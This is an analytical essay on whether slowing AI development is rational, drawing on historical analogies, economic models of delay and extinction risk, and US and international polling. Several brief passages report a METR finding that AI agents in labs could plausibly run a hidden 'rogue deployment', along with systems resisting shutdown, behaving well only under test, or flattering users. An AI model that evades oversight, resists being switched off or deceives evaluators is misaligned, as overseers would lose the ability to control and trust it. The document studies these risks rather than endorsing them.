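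The epidemics feared before the Asilomar conference never happened, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter that called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. But scientists couldn't have known then that the experiments wouldn't cause epidemics. The pause delayed some experiments by only a few months, and it may have prevented a public backlash that would have delayed them for longer.

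The scientists were also lucky. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Researchers could test the danger on a small scale in a sealed room, and no company yet had billions of dollars at stake. Even so, the agreement did not bind the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting a programme that would use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

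### What the Luddites got right

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and their name is now an insult for anyone who opposes technology out of ignorance. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes them as a fairly small group of skilled workers, many of whom had served seven-year apprenticeships. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

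The Luddites knew their trade and were largely right about what would happen to it. In Yorkshire they were mostly croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. In an 1817 petition, the croppers reported that 1,170 of 3,378 men had no work and only 763 had full-time work. They had reason to exaggerate, and trade was also poor after the Napoleonic Wars, but the number of machines had risen enormously. In Bolton, the average weekly pay of handloom weavers fell from about 27 shillings around 1800 to about 9 shillings in the early 1820s.

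Other workers waited a long time for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. After that, wages began to catch up. A cropper who was 30 in 1812 would have been nearly 60 by then. He was right to expect the machines to make him worse off, even though they made his great-grandchildren much better off.

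Transformer's article argues that the Luddites failed because most people gained from cheap cloth, and predicts that opposition to AI will probably fail for the same reason. It may, but we cannot infer from the Luddites' defeat whether they had misjudged the machines, only that their opponents had more power.

### When most people would gain but vote no

The croppers knew they would lose. More often, people know that a change will help some and hurt others but can't tell which group they will be in. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in "Resistance to Reform" (1991) that this uncertainty alone can lead sensible voters to reject a change that would benefit most of them.

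Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow a new machine. Forty of them know that they will gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group she belongs to. Each of them therefore expects

(20/60 × 1) − (40/60 × 1) = −1/3.

All 60 vote against the machine, so it loses 60 to 40. If it had gone ahead, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost, leaving the group better off by 20 in total.

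Each voter in this example works out her prospects correctly, without fearing change or giving losses extra weight. The result still looks just like status quo bias, because the 60 winners would have voted to keep the machine if somebody had introduced it without a vote. Having rejected it, the voters won't learn who would have gained, because they could only find out by trying it.

The winners could promise to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid 0.7, each of the 40 losers could receive 1.05, and everyone would be better off. But once the machine is running, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. A voter who foresees this has good reason not to believe the promise. A small trial that showed people which group they were in would solve the problem, because voters would then approve the machine by 60 to 40.

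Resistance can therefore be rational for each person who resists and still harm the group. But the example assumes that the machine is good for the group. Suppose each loser would lose 2 instead of 1. The uncertain voters would again vote no, but the machine would now leave the group worse off by 20, so their vote would protect the group. The result of the vote is the same in both cases, so to know whether resistance harms the group, we have to know what the technology will do.

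### Why the record can't settle the case of AI

The historical record cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. Suppose 100 civilisations each adopt ten technologies, and each technology has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the civilisation that adopts it. About 35 of them would survive all ten. Historians in all 35 could truthfully write that every warning of extinction had so far been false, but they would be wrong to feel reassured by that.

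This problem affects only warnings of total destruction, and even for those we can look for near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine reportedly refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Several episodes like that would suggest that people survived partly by luck.

Successful warnings are also hard to judge, because they can look like false alarms. Governments acted on chemists' warning about the ozone layer by cutting CFCs, and the layer is still there, yet it appeared among the 88 alleged false alarms. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that cutting CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Programmers likewise spent years correcting the millennium bug, a fault that might have crashed computers on 1 January 2000. Hardly anything went wrong, and people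 still argue about whether it was a false alarm.

We can sometimes tell a successful warning from a false alarm by comparing places that acted with places that didn't. Thalidomide is a clear case because West Germany sold the drug and the United States did not. Nobody could make that comparison for CFCs because all countries share one ozone layer. The same would be true of advanced AI if its harm crossed every border.

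People also disagree about which technologies AI resembles. Those who see it as a new medium compare it with novels and radio, and expect the worry to fade. Leaded petrol is the more natural comparison for anyone who sees AI as an industrial product released before anyone had tested it properly. AI also replaces skilled workers, as the cropping machines did, and has military uses. People can settle the argument in their own minds by choosing one of these comparisons, without examining AI itself.

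The Quillette article concludes that analogies with history are "analogies to nothing at all". That goes too far, and the article itself relies on history when it mentions leaded petrol. Its other evidence is weaker. It reports that 95 per cent of new consumer products fail and infers that most new things are bad, but a product that nobody buys does no lasting harm.

The good warnings came from people with relevant expertise. The experts who warned about leaded petrol had a specific reason to expect harm, since everyone knew that lead was poisonous. At Asilomar, the warnings came from the scientists doing the work. Sony's engineers, by contrast, did not warn about the Walkman. Transformer's article notes that some of the direst warnings about AI come from the companies developing it. This makes them harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology, although a company might exaggerate the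 dangers of its product to advertise its power.

Waiting for a better record is also risky. Orben cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that a technology would be easy to control early on, but hardly anyone knows then what needs controlling. By the time people can see the harm, they have usually built so much around the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. British politicians who wanted to keep children away from online pornography, for example, faced the prospect of checking the age of everyone who used it.

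## Whether waiting is worth its cost in the case of AI

The decision-maker who faced a possible loss of 30 did better to wait for news than to take a good bet at once, because she could not undo the bet, would learn its outcome by waiting, and would lose very little from the delay. People dispute all three assumptions in the case of advanced AI.

### What could not be undone

A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can usually change it or switch it off. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post racist abuse. OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because the new version flattered users too much. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Amodei relies on this kind of control in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he proposes that governments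 be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests.

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online, where copies have circulated ever since. The leak probably did little harm, because LLaMA was weak and better models soon replaced it. Publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be much worse, since users can often remove a model's safeguards.

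People may also come to depend on a system that its owner could still switch off. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Changes to a whole economy would be harder to reverse. Amodei fears that AI could leave countries with very fast growth and very high inequality, and that this combination would be "potentially very hard to unstick". Governments could still tax those who gain most, so whether it would be permanent depends partly on who holds power by then.

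Skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI. A few months after, they found them in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study only compared two periods, so something other than AI use may explain the fall. Doctors can also relearn a skill, at least while someone still knows how to teach it.

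A change is hardest to reverse when it removes the people who would have reversed it. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and Amodei worries that an army of automated drones would not, which could let a government entrench itself permanently. AI systems that escaped human control could have a similar effect. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI, describes its investigation of the most capable systems inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. Staff might easily shut down a minimal one, but that would become harder as the agents improved.

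Only some steps in AI development are irreversible. Releasing a slightly better chatbot is about as reversible as any business decision, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model or losing control of a very capable system is not. The argument for waiting applies mainly to these irreversible steps and to earlier steps that make them hard to avoid.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, thinks that people learn to make a technology safe mostly by using it. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he gives the examples of planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia. Each became safer because ordinary people used it, which exposed problems that engineers fixed in the next version. He thinks AI is becoming safer in the same way, since language models have become better at following their safety rules and doing what users want.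 Halting development would interrupt this process.

This is a good argument about faults that people can survive and notice. But people couldn't learn this way from a system that took control permanently, as Wiener's account of rare disasters implies. Barnett replies that today's models seem ethical in the vast majority of conversations, and that only "bare logical possibility" supports the idea that they are pretending. METR's finding about rogue deployments is now some evidence for a milder version of that worry, but plausible ability and motive are far from proof that any system is waiting for an opportunity to act.

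People also disagree about when safety research is most productive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once companies have built a system that matches human abilities across the board but have not yet released it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use it to help with their research. He thinks the first few months of a pause at that stage would teach them more than the same number of months today, which would make now the wrong time for a company to stop.

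The opposing view is that safety research is already falling behind and needs more time before anyone builds such a system. METR provided some of the best evidence on this in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, safety researchers would have to double their pace to avoid falling further behind.

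METR's estimate is uncertain. Its main measure gives 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI itself, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) infers from this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be improving itself with little human help within a year, and that "we are running out of time".

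AI can speed up safety research too. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI agents at Anthropic that worked as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. An agent can try many ways to raise a score, but this is of little use against a system that behaves well whenever it is being tested. This result is a reason to expect rapid progress on the failures people can measure, and perhaps to worry more about the rest.

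A pause is also useful only if the right people see the evidence and act on it. In October METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or training. That reason for reassurance stops applying as the models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

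The public learned less than METR did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but removing the evidence means that during a delay a few people inside one company could learn a great deal while voters and rival companies learned almost nothing.

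### What waiting costs

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder". Barnett argues more carefully that AI could bring much faster medical progress, greater prosperity and better products to billions of living people. He thinks anyone who believes AI could be powerful enough to kill everyone should also believe it could be powerful enough to cure ageing. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people who might have lived would die in the meantime.

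About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so even if AI would have saved every one of them, a decade's delay would lead to about 620 million deaths, rather than the nearly one billion in Barnett's example. He is still right to refuse that delay, because a one-point reduction in the chance that 8 billion people die saves only 80 million lives on average. By the same count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, which is much less than the ten points in his other example.

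The bar would be lower still if AI prevented only some deaths. Amodei writes that a new drug usually takes seven or eight years to get through the approval process, and that without reform AI would jam the system with candidates. If trials are what delays medicine, a year's delay in AI might postpone cures by less than a year, and faster trials would save lives whether or not AI was delayed. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested slowing general-purpose systems while speeding up specialised medical ones. Barnett doubts this would work. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks only general-purpose AI could speed up all the necessary industries at once.

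Delay also means less economic growth. If AI would raise growth from 2 per cent a year to 10, postponing it by a year would leave people about 7 per cent poorer in every later year than without the delay. Most people would still be getting richer, but the wait could seriously harm a family without clean water or electricity.

The remaining drawback of waiting is that rivals may get ahead. Andreessen thinks the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it and the West will not. If one country waits and another doesn't, the first loses the benefits, and perhaps its influence over how the technology turns out, while everyone still faces the danger. A joint delay avoids this only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating. The leading companies could also wait on their own for as long as their lead lasts, which Bostrom estimates is a few months.

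We can put learning and cost together by returning to the decision-maker. Suppose waiting reveals how the step would turn out with probability q, and otherwise leaves her no wiser. Suppose it also costs her D, on top of the immediate gain of 1 that she gives up. If the news comes, she acts only when it is good, which yields 8 on average. If it doesn't, she faces the same odds as before, worth 2. Waiting therefore yields

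8q + 2(1 − q) − D = 2 + 6q − D.

Acting now yields 3, so waiting is better when D is less than 6q − 1.

If the news is certain to come, she can accept a D of up to 5. If there is an even chance of it, she can accept only 2, and if the chance is below one in six, she should act now even if D is zero. Waiting might also make the step safer. If she learned nothing but engineers used the time to halve the chance of the bad outcome, from 0.2 to 0.1, the step would later be worth 9 − 3 = 6, and she could accept any D below 3. People who want to slow AI usually hope that waiting will bring both information and greater safety.

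### Adopting slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a more realistic economic model of the same choice. A new technology raises productivity in many industries but might also be seriously misused, and society learns about this danger over time. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up as people grow more confident that it is safe. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly whenever other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

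Their most surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. This holds if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In the decision-maker's case, suppose the step becomes twice as powerful, so that the later gain is 20 and the later loss 60, while the immediate gain is still 1. Acting now yields 5 and waiting for certain news yields 16, so the advantage of waiting rises from 5 to 11. But if the loss had stayed at 30 while the gain doubled, the advantage would still be 5. Someone who thinks better AI brings larger benefits but no larger dangers therefore has no reason to accept their result.

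The model also depends on how people learn about harms. Gans (2024) points out that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, it may be better to speed up adoption so that they find the harms sooner. His argument is stronger when people can reverse the adoption. It applies well to a customer service chatbot, which a company can try for a month before going back to human staff, but very poorly to a system that might resist being switched off.

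### How much risk is growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman study misuse, which people could survive, whereas Jones (2023) studies the danger of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but also brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. He admits that he made up the 1 per cent.

Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that each of them consumes in a year. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. Since AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, people should run it. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption, and they should switch it off at once.

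If people do run AI at the 1 per cent risk, they get richer and life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop. The stopping point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Jones finds that people should then run AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

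In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble at the start and asks how large it can be before people should refuse to take it. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
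| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7 per cent. In Jones's units, a year of life is now worth 6 to the average American and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth. That gain is too small to justify much risk, especially as ordinary growth will provide part of it anyway.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does, because people can weigh years of life gained directly against years of life risked. If people gave even more weight to the distant future, they would accept almost no risk for wealth alone. But in one of Jones's calculations, they would accept a risk above 90 per cent if AI also halved the death rate, because a great many future people would live longer too.

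Jones warns that he leaves out safety research, which might justify a delay until the risk is as low as it can get. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause. Houlden later found that his code had sometimes returned a local optimum instead of the best answer overall. Correcting this made a pause the better choice in some cases where it had not been before. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, because humanity could recover from the second.

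### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He argues that without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, after lives that are short compared with what medicine might make possible.

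His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that risk of death people would live about 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, people gain years on average as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave them only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

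This compares launching now with never launching, and hardly anyone who wants to slow AI down is asking for never. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. His answer is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

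| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is enormous, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. On Bostrom's own figures, anyone who thinks the present risk is 50 per cent and that research can reduce it by a tenth each year should want to wait more than nine years.

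One of his simplifications greatly overstates how many people now alive would die during a short delay. To match 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, starting now. That would be about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number, which is lower because most people alive today are not old. With the true rate of about 0.8 per cent, the formula gives a delay of nearly 11 years instead of the 8 months in the table. The correct figure would be somewhat lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But the best delay at a given level of risk is often much longer than the model implies.

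With Bostrom's other additions, the wait usually gets longer if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with the years they already expect to have. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Bostrom also thinks a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and can't wait for better odds.

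The safety windfall affects when to wait. In one scenario, companies are five years from being able to build the system, and the risk, which starts at 50 per cent, falls by a tenth each year until then. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once they can build it. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a pause of under four months is enough, and it would be better to be able to build the system years earlier. Bostrom advises going quickly until the system exists and then being ready to slow down. Safety tests change the best length of the pause, since a company can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2, and in another they shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.2.

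In these models, all the danger comes at launch. METR's concern about rogue deployments is that agents could escape control inside a company before then. If so, hurrying to build the system to study it is itself risky. The plan also requires a company to leave the most valuable product in history unused for a year while competitors catch up, just after racing to build it.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the policy question, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, research might move to less careful countries, or chips might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden burst of progress when it ends. People might also pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Some of these are objections to a badly designed pause, but the last applies even to a well-designed one if it comes too early.

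### Whose lives count

Jones and Bostrom reach such different limits mostly because they make different assumptions about how much longer people would live. If nothing else mattered, a person should accept any risk below one minus the ratio of her present life expectancy to her new one. That limit is 50 per cent if her life expectancy doubles, and 97 per cent if it rises from 40 years to 1,400. For a person who expects AI to make her richer but not to extend her life, the first column of Jones's table gives a limit of about 5 per cent if γ is 2. None of the three models contains evidence about how much longer AI would let people live, or how dangerous it is.

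In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström thinks it reckless to publish this half of the analysis first. Other critics add that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everyone's future on a slim hope of immortality, in which case we might not be here.

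Counting future generations greatly reduces how much safety a delay must bring to be worthwhile. When we counted only the 8 billion people now alive, a year's delay was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points. If we also count future people, and give them ten times as much weight in total as the present population, 0.07 points is enough. Barnett objects that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the loss would be terrible for 8 billion people but would not leave the future empty. He also doubts that anyone can predict how a delay now would affect the distant future. The first argument will persuade only those who think machines could replace us without much being lost, which someone with Cohen's loyalty to existing things would deny. The second is stronger, but extinction is one of the few events whose effect on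 future generations of humans is easy to predict.

Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the patient, in this case the public, for consent. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent to superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. A surgeon does need the patient's consent, but superintelligence would be one operation on every patient at once, and a young and healthy majority could vote to postpone it until those who needed it soonest were dead.

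## Whether public opinion on AI behaves like a bias

Pollsters have questioned Americans about AI many times since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The answers can help us tell whether people are reacting to novelty or judging AI on its merits, because the two should produce different patterns. Writing down the expected patterns before looking at the figures makes the test fairer.

| | If people dislike new things in general | If people are judging AI |
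|---|---|---|
| Age | Older people are more negative | People with more at stake are more negative |
| Use | Non-users are more negative, and worry fades with use | Users change their minds only about what use can teach them |
| Applications | People are about equally wary of all of them | People are warier where more could go wrong |
| Events | Worry fades as AI becomes familiar | Worry rises and falls with the news |
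| Information | Learning more makes no difference | Caution survives a fair briefing, or changes because of it |

Neither column has to be right. People could dislike novelty and also use their judgement. Many may simply follow their party, which would produce swings that neither column predicts.

### How much the wording matters

A common sign of bias is that people change their answers when only the wording changes, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment. Opinion on the pace of AI is much steadier.

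The AP-NORC poll surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In it, 64 per cent said AI was moving "too fast", 8 per cent said "too slow" (Labow), and 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), also let people say they weren't sure. YouGov (2026) asked about pace in May, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives figures from 2023. The last column below leaves out people who were unsure.

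| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

Some pollsters make caution sound more attractive than others do. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent would rather companies took their time and avoided errors, even if breakthroughs came later. The alternative was to go quickly and accept mistakes, which few people would admit to wanting. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a less one-sided question, which set careful development against staying ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters still chose care. Both questions mentioned only a vague drawback of going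 slowly. A question about patients who might die waiting for a cure could get a different answer.

People are less consistent about stopping AI than about slowing it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. Quoting only one of these polls can make the public sound much more radical or much more moderate than it is.

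*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five good surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Many people choose a middle answer when they can, which leaves few who are openly positive. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, though the margin varied with the wording. This agreement between surveys suggests that most people have a real opinion, though it doesn't rule out a bias, since people could be consistently wrong.

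### The young have caught up with the old

Every year Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
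| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

In 2022 these figures looked very much like an aversion to novelty, with the oldest group 16 points more worried than the youngest. By 2026 the gap was 4 points, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least worried. Since 2023 concern has fallen by 12 points in that group and risen by 13 among adults under 30, while the national figure has stayed steady. If people readily accept whatever they grew up with, as Smiley and Fisher suggest, the young should be the least worried.

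In other 2026 polls, too, young people were no longer more relaxed about AI than older people. Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or older. The gap was wider in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In June and July, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error.

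Older people may still prefer caution as a general rule. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of baby boomers in the 2025 Axios poll agreed that companies should go slowly and get AI right, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z and 63 per cent of millennials. Younger people may more often expect AI in particular to do harm.

Young people have reason to worry about AI because most of their working lives are ahead of them. Pew found that 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024. YouGov found in May that young adults were more likely than older people to think AI would bring economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to fear it would replace jobs they depend on. These beliefs are compatible, because a graduate may think AI will make the country richer and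 still not know whether she will be among the losers, like the uncertain voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. When the Annenberg researchers asked in the spring about losing a job or working hours to AI, 44 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 were worried, the most of any age group, compared with 29 per cent of those under 30. The prediction that older people would be more negative about AI was right four years ago, but it now fails in most surveys.

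### People who use AI and people who don't

The prediction about use fits the survey data better. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, and 9 per cent expected it to be good. Among heavy users, 29 per cent expected it to be bad and 29 per cent expected it to be good. Similarly, YouGov (2026) found in March that 62 per cent of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society.

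The gap between users and non-users in the Annenberg survey could mean that fear fades once people try AI, or that people who distrust AI choose not to use it. The national trend gives a rough check. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool by August 2026, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. If use alone accounted for the gap, this increase should have reduced negative opinion by roughly three to six points, but negative opinion has grown in some surveys. Bad news may have cancelled out the effect of use, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to use AI.

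Heavy users are also more positive than non-users about some effects of AI but not others. In the Annenberg surveys, 31 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm education, compared with 49 per cent of non-users, and heavy users were more than twice as likely to expect it to help medical research. But the two groups were about equally likely to expect harm to jobs (57 and 58 per cent) and privacy (69 and 68 per cent). Somebody who uses a chatbot to study French finds out whether it teaches well, but not whether her employer will replace her or who will read her conversations. If people were simply getting used to AI, we would expect heavy users to be less worried about jobs and privacy too.

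Many people use AI while worrying about it. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent said AI products made them nervous and the same percentage expected to use AI more. As with smartphones, use is weak evidence of trust, especially when people have little choice. Nearly a third of workers told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use AI.

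### Different uses, different answers

People judge AI differently depending on its use. The Annenberg researchers asked about 13 areas of life, some in the spring of 2026 and some in the summer. In medical research, 57 per cent expected AI to do good and 16 per cent expected harm. The corresponding figures were 24 and 31 per cent for government services, and 6 and 69 per cent for privacy and data security.

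People also distinguish between letting AI help with a decision and letting it decide. Rutgers found that 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole, if a person made the final choice. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make either decision alone, and roughly half would keep it out of such decisions. Caution is strongest where a mistake could make someone lose a job or their freedom.

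The largest international study of this question is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues. They surveyed 500 people in each of the 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated how much people need each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, to do each job well. They then watched a short film about AI and rated how far AI could ever have those traits. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they would be of AI in each job. AI judges were among the two most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17.

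Dong and colleagues think people fear AI in a job when they doubt that it can have the traits the job needs. If so, the fear follows from a kind of reasoning, although the reasoning could be mistaken. The theory accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in average fear between occupations and countries, but less than half of 1 per cent of the differences between individuals. It also predicts less fear of AI judges than people report. Perhaps people want a judge who can answer for a wrong decision, which is not on the study's list of traits.

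Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. The variation between countries was far greater than chance differences between individuals could produce. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to about half in the United States. AI is about as new to South Koreans as to Americans. An inherited aversion might exist everywhere and vary with culture, but culture would then be most of the explanation.

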